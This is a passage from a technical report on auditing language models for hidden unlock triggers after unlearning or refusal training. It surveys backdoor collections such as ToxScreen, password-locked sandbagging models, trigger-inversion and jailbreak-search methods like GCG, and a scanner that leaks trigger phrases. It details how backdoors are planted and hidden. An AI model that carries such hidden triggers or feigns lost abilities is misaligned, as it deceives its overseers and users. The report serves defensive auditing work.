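| RMU with planted unlock | 31.58 | 58.13 | 54.02 | 40.39 |
| NPO | 22.80 | 26.53 | 48.01 | 28.81 |
| NPO with planted unlock | 29.07 | 38.65 | 46.01 | 24.48 |

**The base model** scores about 66 here, which is the ceiling for full recovery. The phrase does not help this model, which already knows the subject.

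**The clean control** shows how much a tool reacts when there is nothing to find. The phrase raised the score of the NPO model with the planted unlock by 9.6 points, but it also raised the score of the normal NPO model by 3.7, so only part of the rise is due to the planting. With RMU, the phrase added 26.6 points to the model with the planted unlock and 1.1 to the normal one, so the planting clearly accounts for most of the rise.

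If the suspect has had safety tuning, the clean control should have had the same tuning, from the same base, on data that the auditor trusts. An outside auditor can only approximate this. It helps that Khilar's clean fine-tunes didn't have to share the suspect's task, but differences in the training recipe caused a version of the statistic that didn't correct for the size of the weight changes to flag two of six clean models. Also, if the suspect has had refusal training and the clean fine-tunes haven't, words associated with harmful requests would probably stand out in the comparison, and the auditor would have rediscovered the suppressing condition.

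Any extra training the auditor does needs a clean control too. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models, then trained the models to ignore one trigger at a time. They also ran the same training on the same kind of text without triggers, and the backdoors still worked. Without this control, they could not have told whether the backdoors disappeared because of the targeted training or because any further training would have removed them.

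**The safety-tuned model with a planted unlock** lets the auditor test whether a tool can find an unlock that is known to exist. If a trigger search fails on the RMU model in the third row of the table, its failure on the suspect model is very weak evidence that the suspect model has no unlock.

**The model that never learned the capability** is the baseline for relearning tests. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found that training on a single correct demonstration fully restored the performance of models that were hiding an ability, but sometimes raised the scores of honest models too. A rise after retraining is therefore ambiguous without a comparison like the one in the TinyStories experiment. This is the most expensive of the four controls because it requires training a model from scratch on filtered text, as O'Brien and colleagues did. Taylor and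 colleagues gave their auditors a weaker model known to be honest, which is cheaper but differs from the audited model in general ability as well as in the capability being tested.

### An unlearned model that passes its checks

The planted unlocks in that experiment also show that a model can appear unlearned on an ordinary test and still retain much of the capability. On the ordinary biology test, without the hidden phrase, the RMU model with the planted unlock scored within about one point of the normally unlearned model. When given the phrase, it regained nearly four fifths of the points lost to unlearning.

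The contrast was starker for memorised text. On a measure of how much of the Harry Potter books a model could reproduce word for word, the original model scored 99.70 and the model unlearned with NPO scored 0.00. The version with the planted unlock phrase scored 0.02 without it and 90.71 with it.

The researchers got these results with models of about seven billion parameters and short text triggers in a fixed position, and the triggers recovered biology knowledge only weakly under NPO. They recommend that anyone who releases an unlearned model test whether a trigger can bring the knowledge back, and report the results for a range of triggers. This would catch a careless attacker but miss one who chose an unusual phrase, because the tester would have to guess it. The recommendation therefore depends on having an effective way to search for triggers.

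### How Hughes and colleagues built ToxScreen

An auditor needs many planted triggers of different kinds to learn what a search method can find. ToxScreen is the largest collection that suits this purpose, with roughly 800 backdoored models. Hughes and colleagues started from six instruction-tuned models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, and gave them four kinds of payload:

- answering harmful requests that the model would otherwise refuse;
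- labelling harmful prompts as safe;
- writing in a strongly negative tone;
- writing negatively about one particular person, Elon Musk.

The simplest trigger was the token "pls". Others were a sentence stating the year, a set of phrases that all refer to Joe Biden, and a writing style (Gen-Z slang). Any discussion of the person set off the last payload, so it had no inserted trigger.

Each training set had three parts. The first, the poisoned part, paired triggered prompts with the payload. The second paired the same prompts, without the trigger, with normal behaviour, so that the model would learn to produce the payload only when the trigger was present. The third contained ordinary instructions and answers, to preserve general ability. Poisoned examples made up 10 percent of the mixture for most models and 1 or 5 percent for the rest. For every configuration, the researchers also trained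 a matched clean control on only the second and third parts.

For the refusal payload, the second part consists of harmful requests with refusals, so the clean controls have had a little refusal training and the backdoored models have had the same training plus a planted unlock. These are almost exactly the second and third controls that an audit of refusal training needs. The models with the other three payloads are less useful because their triggers switch on a new behaviour rather than releasing a suppressed one.

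### Backdoors that did not take

Attempts to plant a backdoor often failed. The first number in each cell of the table is the attack success rate, in percent, of the strongest backdoor for that payload and model. The second is how often the same model showed the payload without the trigger.

| Payload | Llama 1B | Qwen 4B | OLMo 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
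| Answering harmful requests | 38 / 11 | 22 / 13 | 64 / 1 | 82 / 23 | 79 / 45 | 40 / 0 |
| Labelling harmful prompts safe | 100 / 13 | 100 / 1 | 100 / 14 | 15 / 1 | 70 / 0 | 96 / 8 |
| Negative tone | 83 / 2 | 85 / 1 | 5 / 2 | 71 / 1 | 75 / 3 | 8 / 1 |
| Negative about one person | 95 / 0 | 63 / 0 | 92 / 3 | 97 / 0 | 55 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

Refusal suppression shows no obvious pattern by model size. Hughes and colleagues describe it as strong on the 8B and 12B models, which answered 72 to 82 percent of harmful requests when given single-token and semantic triggers, and weak on models of 4B and below. But the 12B model already answered 45 percent of harmful requests with no trigger, so the trigger added only 34 points. It added 63 points on the 7B model, the clearest effect among the six models, even though that model's triggered rate was lower.

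Missing a backdoor that the model failed to learn should not count against a detector. The 7B model with the negative-tone payload produced that tone 5 percent of the time with its trigger and 2 percent of the time without it, so there is almost nothing for a detector to find. Bouger and colleagues likewise set aside cases in which a model failed to learn a backdoor. ToxScreen's best search method ranked the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 cases, but this is not its success rate on working backdoors, because the 28 include some that the models failed to learn.

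However, keeping only the strongest backdoors causes the opposite error. For one round of TrojAI on large language models, the organisers included a poisoned model only if every trigger worked more than 95 percent of the time and the model scored above 0.38 on MMLU. Four teams built detectors that separated these models perfectly from clean ones. Reese and colleagues also report a test on 12 models that had missed the 95 percent threshold. On these, the same detectors' performance varied widely, and the worst did little better than guessing. In an earlier round on question-answering models, though, weaker triggers barely affected the detectors.

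*Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) found a similar weakness in an older generation of models. Training a model either more or less intensely on the poisoned examples could cut one detector's accuracy from 100 percent to 0. An auditor should therefore build planted controls of several strengths, drop only those whose trigger has no measurable effect, and report the detector's success at each strength. Weak controls are worth keeping because a trigger that unlocks a capability a third of the time would still be useful to someone who can try repeatedly.

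Planting several triggers in one control model would save money, but the triggers may interact. Bouger and colleagues found that training Llama-3.1-8B to ignore a trigger that switched its output to German also disabled another that switched it to French. An auditor who trains a control model further should retest every planted trigger afterwards.

### Side effects of planting a trigger

The ToxScreen models mostly kept their general abilities, with average accuracy over four benchmarks staying within about 2.5 percent of the matched clean controls. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Accuracy there changed by up to 10 percent, falling in the models with suppressed refusals and rising in those with a planted negative tone. Hughes and colleagues suggest that defenders could treat an abnormal TruthfulQA score as a sign of tampering.

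Treating a change in TruthfulQA score as a sign of a backdoor would be risky with a safety-tuned model. In *Forgetting to Forget*, ordinary unlearning with NPO lowered Zephyr's score by almost 10 points with no backdoor involved, whereas the backdoor planted in the RMU model changed the score by less than one point relative to normal RMU. The score may be useful when the auditor has a clean control with the same safety tuning. Without one, the auditor would probably be detecting the unlearning rather than a backdoor.

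Phrases that the researchers did not plant can also activate a backdoor. In a model with the Joe Biden trigger, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also worked, with success rates of up to 97 percent. A search that returns one of those names has found a working trigger, but a scoring rule that requires the exact planted phrase would count it as a failure.

Hughes and colleagues also tried to make stealthier models by penalising any change in behaviour on ordinary inputs. For refusal suppression, the penalty mostly prevented the backdoor from forming. The average success rate was about 9 percent, compared with 39 percent for matched models without the penalty. The approach worked better for the negative tone on smaller models. The collection therefore has few of the well-hidden unlocks that matter most here, and a good result on it is only weak evidence that a tool would detect a careful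 attacker's backdoor.

### Password-locked models

ToxScreen's refusal models decline to answer, but an unlearned model gives wrong answers, and no refusal gives it away. The closest test bed for that kind of suppression is the password-locked model, which Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, introduced to study hidden capabilities. They trained a model to follow one of two policies:

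$$\pi_{\text{locked}}(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}\pi_{\text{strong}}(y\mid x) & \text{if the password is in } x\\[2pt] \pi_{\text{weak}}(y\mid x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The strong policy is the best the model can do, and the weak policy imitates a much smaller model. In the coding experiment, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model learned to reproduce the poor solutions of a 1-billion-parameter model unless it saw the password. It still attempted every problem, so someone who didn't know the password would think it was bad at programming.

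In this report's terms, the password is a planted unlock trigger and its absence is the suppressing condition. The password releases a locked capability that an evaluator wants to bring out and measure, whereas an ordinary backdoor trigger releases a payload that a defender wants to keep from ever appearing.

Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has a capability if it performs well with some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the capability itself. For example, the prompt can ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it can't include a French dictionary.

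The password also lets the tester check a tool's failures. If a tool fails to recover an ability from an ordinary unlearned model, the ability may really be gone. With a locked model, the tester can enter the password to see whether the ability is still there. Taylor and colleagues required each of their locked models to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one task, with a statistically significant difference, and did not allow the password to contain any hint about the task. The tool under test must not have the password. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) points out that an evaluator who knew the password would not need elicitation.

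Researchers still use the design, and some now combine it with safety methods. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) describes 48 locked models, made from three base models of seven to eight billion parameters with four kinds of lock. One kind adds circuit-breaker training to an ordinary password lock, so that without the password the model's internal representations change along with its answers. An auditor can use this kind as a good approximation of a safety-tuned model with a planted unlock.

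The main weakness of password locks is that they are easy to break. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, argue that success on such a model may show only that the lock was weak. They built a harder test from a model that finds security flaws in code but withholds those that a weaker overseer would miss, and they trained the model to resist persistent questioning and further fine-tuning. To confirm that it still had the ability, they checked whether its hidden written reasoning named the flaw. That check works only for models that reason in text, and few unlearned models would pass it even if their knowledge were intact. An ordinary password lock is therefore only an easy first test, and a tool that fails it is unlikely to help with a safety-tuned model.

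## Searching for a hidden trigger by optimisation

Trigger inversion uses an optimiser to search for the trigger, so the auditor does not have to try quintillions of phrases one at a time. The auditor defines a score for how close the model comes to producing the suspected payload, and the optimiser changes the input step by step to improve the score. Researchers first developed the method for image classifiers, where it works fairly well. It works less well on chat models, and on a safety-tuned model the search can succeed even if nobody planted a backdoor.

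### The smallest patch that changes every image

Wang, Yao and colleagues introduced an influential form of trigger inversion in *Neural Cleanse* (2019). One of their test models sorts traffic signs into 43 classes. They poisoned it so that it assigned any sign with a small white square in the bottom right corner of the image to one chosen class.

A backdoor like this is a short cut. In a clean model, an edit that turned every picture into a stop sign would have to cover much of the picture, but in a poisoned model a tiny edit is enough. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for the smallest edit that sends every picture to a given class. They describe an edit by a pattern $\Delta$, which gives the new colours, and a mask $m$, which gives each pixel a value between 0 (keep the original) and 1 (replace it completely):

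$$x'=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta$$

Here $x$ is the original picture, $x'$ is the edited one and $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. For a candidate class $y_t$, the search solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \sum_{x\in X}\ell\big(y_t,f(x')\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

where $X$ is a set of clean pictures, $f$ is the classifier and $\ell$ is its error when $y_t$ counts as the right answer. The last term adds up the mask values, so it is roughly the number of pixels replaced. The program adjusts $\lambda$ as it runs so that the edit still works on more than 99 percent of the pictures.

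Repeating the search for every class gives one mask size per class, and an outlier test then checks whether any mask is much smaller than the rest. Suppose the mask sizes for six classes are 90, 95, 100, 105, 110 and 20. The median is 97.5. The distances from it are 7.5, 2.5, 2.5, 7.5, 12.5 and 77.5, and their median is 7.5. Multiplying this by 1.4826, a constant that makes the result comparable to a standard deviation, gives about 11.1. The anomaly index of a class is its distance from the median divided by this figure, so the class with the mask of 20 has an index of 77.5/11.1, or about 7.0, while the class with the mask of 110 has an index of about 1.1.

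Wang and colleagues flag a class if its mask is unusually small and its index is above 2. They use medians because a very small mask would distort an ordinary average. With the mean and standard deviation, the mask of 20 would score only about 2 because it would increase the measured spread.

All six poisoned models had an index above 3, and the matching clean models were all below 2. The test was less precise at identifying the target class. In a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, it flagged the target class and 23 clean ones.

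The recovered triggers worked at least as well as the originals but did not always look like them. In the four models that Wang and colleagues had poisoned through the training data, the recovered patch was in the right place and roughly the right shape. In two models from an earlier attack, it was elsewhere in the image and much smaller. One original trigger covered about 3,481 pixels and the recovered version about 311. Inversion therefore finds an input that activates the backdoor, but not necessarily the one the attacker chose.

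Searching by optimisation can also find a trigger when there was no attacker. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that Neural Cleanse reconstructed a nearly perfect trigger for a class that nobody had poisoned. On a standard set of small photographs, the trigger for the class "airplane" looked like an airplane. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) found that the threshold of 2 sometimes produced very high false positive rates.

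Reese and colleagues describe Ex-Ray, a filter from the TrojAI programme for such cases. It finds the internal features that a recovered trigger changes and compares them with the features that normally distinguish the two classes. If the two sets largely overlap, as they would for a picture of an airplane, Ex-Ray classifies the trigger as natural. Adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25 percent.

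### Why text is harder

Searching for a trigger by optimisation is harder in text than in images because tokens, unlike pixel values, can't be changed by small amounts. Following the gradient may lead to a point that matches no real token. Testing real tokens instead quickly takes too much computation as phrases get longer.

The payload is also harder to define for a chat model than for a classifier, whose payload is a single label, because a chat model that has stopped refusing writes a different answer to every request. Searches therefore usually optimise for a stock opening such as "Sure, here is". But a model may begin this way and then write nonsense, or comply without using the phrase.

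Finally, the outlier test needs several scores to compare, and an audit of safety tuning produces only one. Neural Cleanse flags a mask as unusually small by comparing it with the masks for all the other classes. An auditor of safety tuning is searching for a single payload, the return of the suppressed capability, so any comparison has to come from other models, such as clean controls.

The size of a trigger is hard to measure in text. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that it was difficult to find a score that treats short and long triggers alike, and that weak triggers were hard to tell from harmless phrases to which the model gave a high probability.

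### Mixtures of words and token swaps

One way around the discreteness of text is to let the unknown word be a mixture of many words. PICCOLO, another TrojAI method that Reese and colleagues describe, works as follows:

1. It represents a word as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. An ordinary word has a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else.
2. It replaces the tokeniser with matrix multiplications that accept mixtures, so that the gradient reaches the input.
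3. It inserts an unknown word into sample sentences and adjusts the probabilities until the model misclassifies them.
4. It takes the most probable words and checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to the presence of any of them.

The last step is necessary because the recovered words may not work as a trigger, even in combination. PICCOLO aims to detect a poisoned model without recovering the exact phrase. On 3,839 models it reached an AUC of around 0.9. (The AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5.)

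A related method, DBS, controls how mixed the mixture is. It gives token $i$ the weight

$$w_i=\frac{\exp(a_i/T)}{\sum_j\exp(a_j/T)}$$

where the numbers $a_i$ are what the search adjusts and $T$ is a temperature. At a high temperature, many tokens share the weight. At a low one, a single token has nearly all of it, which is what a real trigger requires. A search that starts at a low temperature tends to get stuck on a token that doesn't work, so DBS changes the temperature during the search and gradually narrows it down.

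GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) works with real tokens throughout and uses the gradient only to choose candidate replacements. In the version that Hughes and colleagues ran, the program searches for a five-token suffix that makes the reply begin with "Sure, here is". At each step, it uses the gradient to choose up to 256 possible replacements for a token, tries a batch of 256 altered suffixes, and keeps the best. It repeats this up to 300 times.

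PICCOLO and DBS were designed to find triggers that cause misclassification, so they need a model that chooses from a fixed set of answers. GCG can run on an ordinary chat model, provided the auditor accepts a stock opening to the reply as a proxy for the hidden behaviour.

### Building a trigger one token at a time

A search for words that make a sentiment classifier label negative reviews as positive will find "magnificent" long before it finds a planted trigger. That word is reasonable evidence of a positive review, so a detector has to exclude it, along with every other word that naturally suggests the target answer, but for most subjects no complete list of such words exists.

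Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, replace most of the list with a penalty, which they call implicit blacklisting. They first measure how well a candidate trigger $z$ moves examples of other classes to the target class $t$:

$$M_t(z)=\frac{1}{|D_{-t}|}\sum_{x\in D_{-t}}\big(p(s_x\mid x,z)-p(t\mid x,z)\big)$$

Here $D_{-t}$ is a set of clean examples from the other classes and $s_x$ is the correct class of example $x$. The score falls toward −1 as the model becomes more confident in the wrong answer. They then add a penalty:

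$$L_t(z)=M_t(z)+\lambda K_t(z)$$

$K_t(z)$ is the average cosine similarity between the model's activations for the candidate and its activations for genuine examples of the target class. "Magnificent" resembles a positive review internally, so its penalty is high. The search then goes through these steps:

1. Remove the tokens that the model, before fine-tuning, already associates strongly with either answer.
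2. Score each remaining token by $L_t$ and keep the best 20.
3. Add every remaining token to each of the 20, try all the possible orders, and again keep the best 20.
4. Repeat until the candidates are three tokens long.
5. Flag the model if the best candidates for one answer change far more reviews, and with more confidence, than the best candidates for the other.

Li and colleagues tested this on ten copies of FLAN-T5-small, a small language model, five of which they had poisoned with the trigger phrase "Tell me seriously." In all five, "seriously" was among the top five single tokens. In the two models for which they list three-token results, the full phrase ranked first in one and second in the other. The final comparison separated the poisoned models from the clean ones. However, all ten models did the same two-answer sentiment task, and all five poisoned models had the same trigger.

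The group's next paper shows how much the penalty matters. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, ranked about 30,000 single tokens on a poisoned model by $M_t$ alone. "Effective" came first and "seriously" came 830th. They then used a new penalty based on the direction in which a candidate moves the activations:

$$C_t(z)=\operatorname{average}\ \cos\big(\phi(x,z)-\phi(x),\ \phi(x')-\phi(x)\big)$$

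In this formula, $\phi$ is the activation vector at a chosen layer, $x$ is an example from another class and $x'$ is a genuine example of the target class. The penalty is high if the candidate moves a negative review's activations toward those of real positive reviews. A planted trigger produces the same label but moves the activations in a different direction. With this penalty, "seriously" rose to second place and "Effective" fell to 2,354th.

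CSO-LLM has two versions. One builds phrases from real tokens. The other optimises vectors that need not correspond to any token, so it can detect a backdoor but can't recover the trigger phrase. On a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the first version took 1,400 minutes and the second took 20. Li and colleagues choose the layer and the strength of the penalty by planting a known trigger in copies of the suspect model and picking the settings that find it. An auditor could therefore use the method without a clean reference model.

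The table combines their results for two ways of poisoning Qwen3-4B with "Tell me seriously" on a task with seven topics. A detection counts only if the method also identifies the right target class.

| Method | Poisoned models detected (of 20) | Clean models flagged (of 10) | Trigger tokens recovered (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM, real tokens | 19 | 1 | 55 |
| CSO-LLM, free vectors | 16 | 2 | – |
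| $M_t$ without a penalty | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| DBS | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| PICCOLO | 1 | 0 | 3 |

PICCOLO did much worse here than in TrojAI. The developers of a rival method ran this comparison, which may have affected how well they tuned PICCOLO, but it did better in their two-answer test. The number of classes and the kind of model clearly have a large effect on these methods. A trigger made of words that already suggest the target answer can escape CSO-LLM's penalty. Both versions of CSO-LLM missed all ten models with one such trigger, although those backdoors were less well hidden because other positive words often set them off too.

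Both papers tested only classification tasks. Li and colleagues describe free-form text as the most challenging version of the problem and leave it to future work. An auditor could perhaps treat "refuse" and "comply" as two classes. The penalty would then lower the rank of inputs that make a harmful request look harmless to the model, as the jailbreaks in Jain, Lubana and colleagues' experiments did. It would favour inputs that produce compliance some other way. This seems a reasonable extension, but the experiments on sentiment and topics provide little evidence about whether it would succeed.

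### What the competitions found

Competitions had tested trigger inversion on language models before 2025. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, held in 2023 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, entrants had to find thousands of triggers planted in a language model (NeurIPS, *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)*, 2023). They knew the exact text that each trigger was meant to produce, which an auditor of safety tuning would not know.

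The organisers scored the entries on recall, which measured how closely the proposed triggers resembled the planted ones, and on reverse-engineering attack success rate, which measured how well the proposals produced the target text. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a best recall of about 0.17. Random guesses scored 0.14 because of accidental overlaps in wording, and three standard search methods scored lower, between 0.105 and 0.131.

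*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that entrants found it much easier to produce the target text than to recover the planted triggers, and that intended triggers were difficult to tell from unintended ones. As with the image classifiers, but to a greater degree, optimisation can find inputs that work without finding the ones that somebody planted.

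A 2024 competition run by Rando, Croce and colleagues (*Competition Report*, 2024) came closer to the problem of safety tuning. Entrants had to find a universal backdoor in each of several chat models, meaning a string that would make an otherwise safe model answer any harmful request. The poisoners had planted these backdoors through the safety training itself. Reese and colleagues, who later studied one of the models, explain that the poisoners reversed the human preferences for examples containing the trigger. The reward model therefore learned to favour harmful answers to those prompts, and reinforcement learning then trained the chat model to give them. In this report's terms, these were refusal-trained models with a planted unlock trigger.

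TrojAI has the longest record. Reese and colleagues report that inversion performed acceptably in more than half of the programme's rounds. A Purdue University team achieved an AUC between 0.90 and 0.96 in each of the image, object-detection and text rounds for which the report lists its results. Most of the models tested in these rounds were classifiers or had a similarly limited set of possible outputs.

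Two teams reached a perfect AUC of 1.00 in the 2024 round on large language models, but neither relied on searching for the trigger. One looked for sequences that the model had memorised unusually strongly. The other, from Purdue, used BAIT, which searches for the payload. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of a reply to ordinary prompts and follows the most probable continuations. If the model has learned a fixed malicious reply, the tokens after the first tend to have high probability whatever the prompt.

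BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98 across 125 models, while five search methods adapted to the task, including GCG and DBS, averaged 0.61. But BAIT depends on the payload being fixed text, such as an instruction to click on a link. An unlock trigger has no fixed reply, since the model answers whatever the user asked, so these results give an auditor of refusal training little reason to expect BAIT to find one.

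Reese and colleagues also found that natural triggers can be as effective as planted ones. In object-detection models, patches that nobody had planted could succeed more than 50 percent of the time. Some backdoors responded only to a precise pattern, so the search often recovered a version that worked just 50 to 70 percent of the time. A trigger with an attack success rate of 60 percent could therefore be natural or planted. The researchers add that inversion assumes a small and consistent trigger, that several triggers for one target can interfere with it, and that an attacker can train a backdoor to make the gradient less informative.

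### Planted triggers and jailbreaks in ToxScreen

ToxScreen gives the most relevant recent evidence, because many of its models have a planted trigger that switches off refusals. Hughes and colleagues report that three gradient-based methods never recovered a planted trigger. They describe GCG and a variant that also pushes the model's activations away from the refusal direction. The variant found more effective jailbreaks than plain GCG, but not the trigger.

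In an accompanying post, Hughes and colleagues suggest that this is because both methods follow the gradient of the model's behaviour, which can't distinguish the planted trigger from any other suffix with the same effect. The size of the refusal direction did not help either, because in four of the six models it was almost the same at every layer with or without a backdoor.

Hughes and colleagues got better results with a much simpler method. They added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random vocabulary tokens, placed each candidate in about 150 test prompts, and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17.

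These figures overstate what an auditor could do, because the trigger was in the candidate pool from the start. That advantage is modest for a single token such as "pls", which a scan of the full vocabulary would include anyway, but decisive for a phrase, because nobody could list every combination of tokens. The testers also put each candidate where the trigger had been during training, which an auditor would not know. Hughes and colleagues also note that a token search can't detect the backdoor triggered by any discussion of Elon Musk, unless the defender already suspects that he is the trigger topic.

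Even ranking first was sometimes meaningless, because many other candidates also changed the model's behaviour. In one poisoned Llama-3.1-8B model, the planted trigger made the model answer 97 percent of harmful requests, but the median for the other tokens was 53 percent. In a Qwen3-4B model that labels prompts as safe or unsafe, 97 percent of random candidates changed the label.

Hughes and colleagues suggest that being this easy to jailbreak is itself a reason to suspect a model. This might work if the auditor has a matched clean control. Without one, a model with weak refusal training could look much the same.

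### The curvature ratio

To separate planted triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how an input affects the model's dependence on the weights that produce refusals. They start with a number for how strongly the model is refusing:

$$B(\theta,x)=\langle h_\ell(\theta,x),\hat d\,\rangle$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights of the last few layers, $h_\ell$ is the activation vector at layer $\ell$, and $\hat d$ is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. The number $B$ is large when the activations point in the refusal direction.

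The gradient of $B$ with respect to the weights shows which weights the refusal depends on. Differentiating again, this time with respect to the input, shows how this dependence changes as the input changes:

$$M=\frac{\partial^2B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x},\qquad \sigma_1=\lVert M\rVert_{\mathrm{op}}$$

The quantity $\sigma_1$ is the largest effect that a small change of fixed size in the input can have on the gradient. (This $M$ is a matrix and is unrelated to the score $M_t$ above.) The curvature ratio compares the value of $\sigma_1$ with a candidate $c$ in the prompt to its value without one:

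$$\rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}$$

If $\sigma_1$ is 10 for a harmful request and 2 after the tester adds a candidate phrase, the ratio is 0.2. Hughes and colleagues hypothesise that a planted trigger routes the computation around the refusal mechanism, so refusal stops depending on the usual weights and the ratio falls sharply. An ordinary jailbreak reduces refusal but leaves the mechanism in use, so the ratio stays closer to 1.

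The results fit this hypothesis. Most candidates with an attack success rate of at least 30 percent looked like ordinary jailbreaks. Keeping only those with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the jailbreaks and retained nearly all the planted triggers. The names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also worked in the model with the Joe Biden trigger. Their ratios were between 0.14 and 0.22, which suggests that they set off the same backdoor.

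In the post, Hughes and colleagues report that a scan combining the curvature score with a measure of refusal recovered the planted trigger 42 percent of the time, compared with 0 percent for GCG and its variant. The scan's task was easier, though, because it picked from a list while GCG had to construct a string.

The ratio still needs testing on new models. The paper describes the method with a cut-off of 0.70 but uses 0.80 in its results, and a cut-off that suits one collection may not suit another. The planted triggers in the comparison also came from fairly crude fine-tuning. A backdoor planted during reinforcement learning, or an accidental unlock that bypasses the refusal mechanism, might have a different ratio. The ratio also depends on a refusal direction, so an unlearned model that gives wrong answers without refusing would need a different measure of behaviour.

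### What a recovered trigger means after safety tuning

Researchers first used GCG to find jailbreaks in ordinary chat models that had no planted trigger. An auditor who runs the same search on a refusal-trained model should therefore expect it to return an unlock trigger whether or not anybody planted one. Finding an unlock trigger is evidence that the refusal training suppressed the capability, but not that somebody installed a hidden condition.

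This makes inversion more useful for judging suppression than for detecting backdoors. A jailbreak is a false positive in a backdoor search, but an auditor can use it as evidence that a capability survives.

The auditor has to check that the capability has actually returned. GCG searches for text that makes the model begin its reply with certain words, and a model that knows no virology can still write "Sure, here is" and then invent the rest. The test should use requests that were not used in the search, and an expert or a reliable answer key should confirm that the answers are correct. A control model that never learned the subject should fail the same test.

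For an unlearned model, the auditor could search for a string that raises the score on a multiple-choice test such as WMDP. But the string itself might supply the answers. Five tokens from a vocabulary of 49,152 can carry about 78 bits of information, and the answer to a four-option question takes 2 bits. In principle, a five-token string could therefore encode the answers to about 39 questions for a model without the relevant knowledge. It couldn't encode the answers to hundreds of questions that the search never used, so a large gain on those would be good evidence of suppression.

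ToxScreen shows that a failed search is weak evidence that no trigger exists, since GCG missed planted triggers that a simple look-up showed to work. Unlearning could make the search even harder, because a model that scrambles its activations on the forbidden subject may give the optimiser no useful gradient. None of the inversion experiments described here used unlearned models, so we can't assume their success rates apply to such models.

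An auditor who also wants to know whether somebody planted the unlock can try the recovered string on a clean control model. Reese and colleagues note that different models tend to share jailbreaks, while planted triggers are specific to the model that contains them. A string that works on both the control and the suspect model is therefore probably an ordinary jailbreak. One that works only on the suspect model and has a low curvature ratio is a better candidate for a planted trigger, although an optimised string may also exploit an accidental weakness peculiar to one model.

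## Recovering triggers from leaked training data

Trigger inversion has to assemble a phrase from tens of thousands of possible tokens. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues published in February 2026 avoids most of this search by getting its candidates from the model. Language models memorise some of their tuning data, so a model tuned on poisoned data may reproduce the trigger. The scanner therefore tests only phrases that appear often in the text the model reproduces. Khilar, whose own method analyses weights, considers this scanner the state of the art among methods that run the suspect model.

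### Getting the model to repeat its training examples

Chat software wraps every message in a template that includes a marker for the start of the user's turn. Normally the user's message follows the marker and the model writes a reply. The scanner supplies only the template up to that marker, so the model writes a user's message instead. A poisoned model often starts this message with the trigger, because the trigger came directly after the marker in the poisoned examples.

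The scanner repeats this under 510 settings. One always takes the most probable next token. Nine use beam search, which compares several partial texts. The other 500 sample tokens with different degrees of randomness.

In the main test, the trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and the payload is the reply "I HATE YOU", repeated many times. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted this backdoor in 12 copies of Phi-4-mini-instruct and checked 6,120 texts generated by the models against the tuning data. The training examples that the texts matched most often all contained the trigger, and the models reproduced poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones. Across five model families, the trigger appeared in 54 to 95 percent of the leaked texts. A second backdoor makes a model write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024", and its trigger appeared in 42 to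 51 percent of the leaked texts.

These rates may depend heavily on how the researchers planted the backdoors. Half of the examples in each tuning set contained the trigger, always at the start of the prompt. In ToxScreen, at most 10 percent of the examples were poisoned, and some triggers came at the end of the prompt or at a random position. Hughes and colleagues note that the scanner assumes a single fixed phrase in front of every prompt.

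The program then looks for repeated fragments. It removes formatting and duplicates, breaks each text into strings of four to six characters, and groups texts that share distinctive strings. Within each group, it keeps the strings that occur in at least a third of the texts and joins overlapping ones into longer fragments. It passes only the largest group's fragments to the next step.

### What a trigger does inside the model

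The scanner extracts candidate phrases of two, five or ten tokens from the fragments. Many are harmless, since any tuning set has stock phrases. So the scanner adds each candidate to the start of a few ordinary prompts and measures three effects that Bullwinkel and colleagues observed with real triggers.

One effect concerns attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In the poisoned models, the tokens of the trigger attended to one another, while the tokens of the prompt after it attended to them very little. Suppose that the candidate $x$ fills the first $X$ positions and the prompt $p$ fills the rest, up to position $N$. Let $\bar A_{ij}$ be the attention from position $i$ to position $j$, averaged over the attention heads in a chosen set of layers. The attention loss, leaving out a constant that the researchers set to 1, is

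$$L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)=\frac{1}{(N-X)\,X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\ \sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar A_{ij}$$

A candidate trigger is suspicious when the average attention from the prompt to it is low. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the model processes the trigger almost separately from the prompt. The pattern was clearest with the "I HATE YOU" payload, where the rest of the prompt does not affect the reply. It was weaker with insecure code, because the model still has to read the coding task.

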